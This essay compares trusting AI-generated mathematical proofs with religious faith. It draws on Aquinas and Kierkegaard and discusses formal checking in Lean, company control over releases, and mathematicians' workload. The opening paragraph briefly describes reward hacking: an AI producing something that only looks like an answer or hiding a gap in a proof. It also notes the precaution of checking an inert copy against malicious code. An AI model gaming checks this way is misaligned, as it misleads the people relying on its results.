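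An AI system can also produce something that only looks like an answer. A pupil who gets marks for finished proofs may hide a gap and hope the teacher misses it. AI developers call similar behavior in their systems reward hacking. The Lean and Mathlib communities guarded against it by checking an inert copy of the proof, so that any malicious code in the original would have no effect. They were right to be as careful as they would be with a stranger's work. Aquinas would have found it absurd to examine a message for tricks once he knew it came from God, although the rule about false prophets in Deuteronomy 13 is a similar precaution.

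An occasional error also damages trust in an AI system less than it damages faith in a source believed to be infallible. Mathematicians could throw out three manuscripts and keep reading the rest because they had never assumed the model was infallible. Lange fears that other users will assume it is.

### Beyond us for now, or for good

A mystery of faith is beyond every human mind in this life, but little suggests that the new theorems are. Edward Witten, who helped write the official description of the Yang–Mills problem, points out in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that the new proof builds on Tadeusz Balaban's work from the 1980s. "If there had been ten Balabans," he says, it would have been finished by the 1990s. On that estimate, people were capable of the proof but lacked the time and patience for it, and perhaps the interest.

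The Riemann proof may shrink too, since Datta reports that one team has cut it to about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original. If the report is accurate, our reader could read it in 21 hours at one line a second, but would need much longer to understand it.

People are also poor judges of where the limit is. After the August results, The Decoder wrote that the great prize problems were as far out of reach for AI as for humans, but OpenAI announced its solution to one of them on 8 September.

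Some theorems will probably always be beyond human reach because even their shortest proofs are too long. Suppose a formula could take the length of any provable statement and give an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. A computer could then determine whether any statement was provable by trying every possible proof up to that limit. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no computer can determine this for every statement. So no such formula exists, and some statements must have shortest proofs that are vastly longer than the statements themselves. An AI system might one day find and check a proof that no person could read in a lifetime.

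Such a theorem would resemble a mystery, since people would have to accept it from a source that can do what they never could. The difference is that a person could follow any page of the proof, but there would be too many pages for her to follow them all. If Aquinas is right, she could not follow even one page of a proof of the Trinity, because its premises would have to come from a grasp of what God is, which she lacks.

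The theorem would also fit neither of Aquinas's groups. The farmer who can't prove that God exists can ask a philosopher who can, but nobody has proved the Trinity. At present the farmer has no such expert to ask about the theorem's 17 million lines, but he could run the checker himself on a big enough computer. In practice he will believe the dozens of people who have run it. Trusting their testimony about a check is much more ordinary than trusting testimony about the inner life of God.

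### Somebody to trust, and something to wait for

According to Rooney, a believer trusts God himself, whereas the demons, like the detective who taps the telephone, only work out that the speaker is reliable. Someone who believes an AI system because of its track record is like the detective. If the answer is wrong, she may lose money, but it would be strange for her to feel betrayed by the software, though lonely people do sometimes feel betrayed by chatbots.

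She may well feel betrayed by the company. OpenAI says of the August results that the system generated the arguments and that "we take responsibility for their correctness". The Leiden Declaration likewise asks that a human answer for each result. This gives the reader a person to trust. Alpöge can vouch for the Riemann proof because the checkers accepted it, though he understands parts of it no better than anyone else. He is in some ways like a parish priest who teaches the doctrine of the Trinity but can't explain it either, except that the priest's parishioners are ultimately trusting God, while Alpöge's readers are ultimately trusting a program.

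Believers also expect to understand revealed truths one day, in heaven. Mathematicians may understand AI answers sooner, but they have less assurance that they will. The Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to work that will explain the new ideas. Researchers put the unit distance argument to a new use within a week, which shows that this can happen quickly.

But nobody has promised it, and it depends on people doing the work. Suppose an expert needs a month to study one of the October manuscripts properly. One person would need sixty years to study all 722. If 3,000 mathematicians could share them equally, each would need about a week, but only a few of the 3,000 can read any given manuscript, and the next release may be larger. Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, has warned that mathematicians who used to be short of proofs may soon have more than they can review, a problem that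 does not arise in heaven as Aquinas describes it.

Gowers fears that people will stop training for the work at all. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) goes further and urges mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI and return to a science centred on human understanding. Kirwin Hampshire, a mathematician whose essay is discussed in The Decoder, thinks the loss is spiritual. He describes making new mathematics as one of the ways people have "encountered the divine and mystical", which places religion in the search for answers rather than in receiving them. Lessing, who said he would choose the search for truth over truth itself, would have agreed with him, but a patient waiting for a new antibiotic would probably rather have the answer.

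### Who controls the source

The earlier trouble with bishops, rabbis and censors arose because people control what others hear of God, even though nobody controls God himself. A company has more control over an AI system than any bishop has over a revelation. The Catholic Church says that it may not add to what the apostles handed on, whereas OpenAI can retrain its model and decide who may use it and which of its answers to publish.

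OpenAI announced its Yang–Mills result on 26 October and gave the 1,147-page proof to the five physicists, who said on 10 November that they were satisfied and released the Lean code. They withheld the written proof, which they said they did "not claim to fully understand". In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit complains that for a month outsiders who knew the subject could not challenge OpenAI's claim. Douglas and colleagues reply that a check before release is valuable, and their discovery that the first theorem was too weak supports them. They also concede that a group should not set the rules for its own delays, and on 25 November they released everything they had. The rabbis never made that concession about the majority, and I doubt that many censors in Rome did.

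Mathematicians have tried to set terms for the companies. The advisory panel that OpenAI consulted asked the companies to publish promptly, to disclose the model, prompts and computing they used, and not to turn results into marketing, as Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports. In October OpenAI published estimates of the computing, but not the model's name or the prompts. Woit's *Getting Access* relays a secondhand report, which may be inaccurate, that a small group of American theorists is arranging preferred access to the companies' best models. If it is accurate, a few scholars could question the source of the answers directly, while the others would have to wait for what those few chose to pass on.

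Publishing an answer weakens this control when other people can check it. Woit says that within hours of the Yang–Mills code's release, other groups were using AI agents to write their own explanations of it. A company that releases a formal proof gives up the power to say whether it is valid. It keeps that power over answers nobody else can test, such as a forecast for 2050 or advice on how to govern a country. Lange's worry about systems that shape what their users see is most serious in these cases.

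### The genius, the apostle and the model

Kierkegaard's distinction between a genius and an apostle is quite a good way to classify AI answers. People judge a genius by what he produces, and they eventually absorb his ideas. They believe an apostle because of who sent him, and they never absorb his message in the same way. An AI system that supplies a proof belongs with the genius, because mathematicians can check the proof without asking whether the system has authority. Their students may eventually learn its ideas from a textbook.

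When an AI system gives an answer that nobody can check or follow, its users, like an apostle's listeners, can only accept or reject the bare statement. But Kierkegaard thought an apostle was worth hearing because God had sent him, and an AI system has no such authority. It has a record, perhaps a very good one, which is the kind of credential an expert has. Kierkegaard would have said that believing a source because of its record amounts to grading it like an examiner, but that is how people should judge an AI system.

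AI companies sometimes ask people to take their word for a result. On 21 September, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that its new model had resolved more than a hundred long-standing open problems, but did not say which ones. For fifteen days mathematicians had only the company's word, and some of them complained. Kierkegaard's apostle also has only his word to offer, but he gains nothing by it and expects to suffer, whereas OpenAI was hoping to sell shares. The company published the manuscripts on 6 October, and within a day somebody had found a sign error in them.
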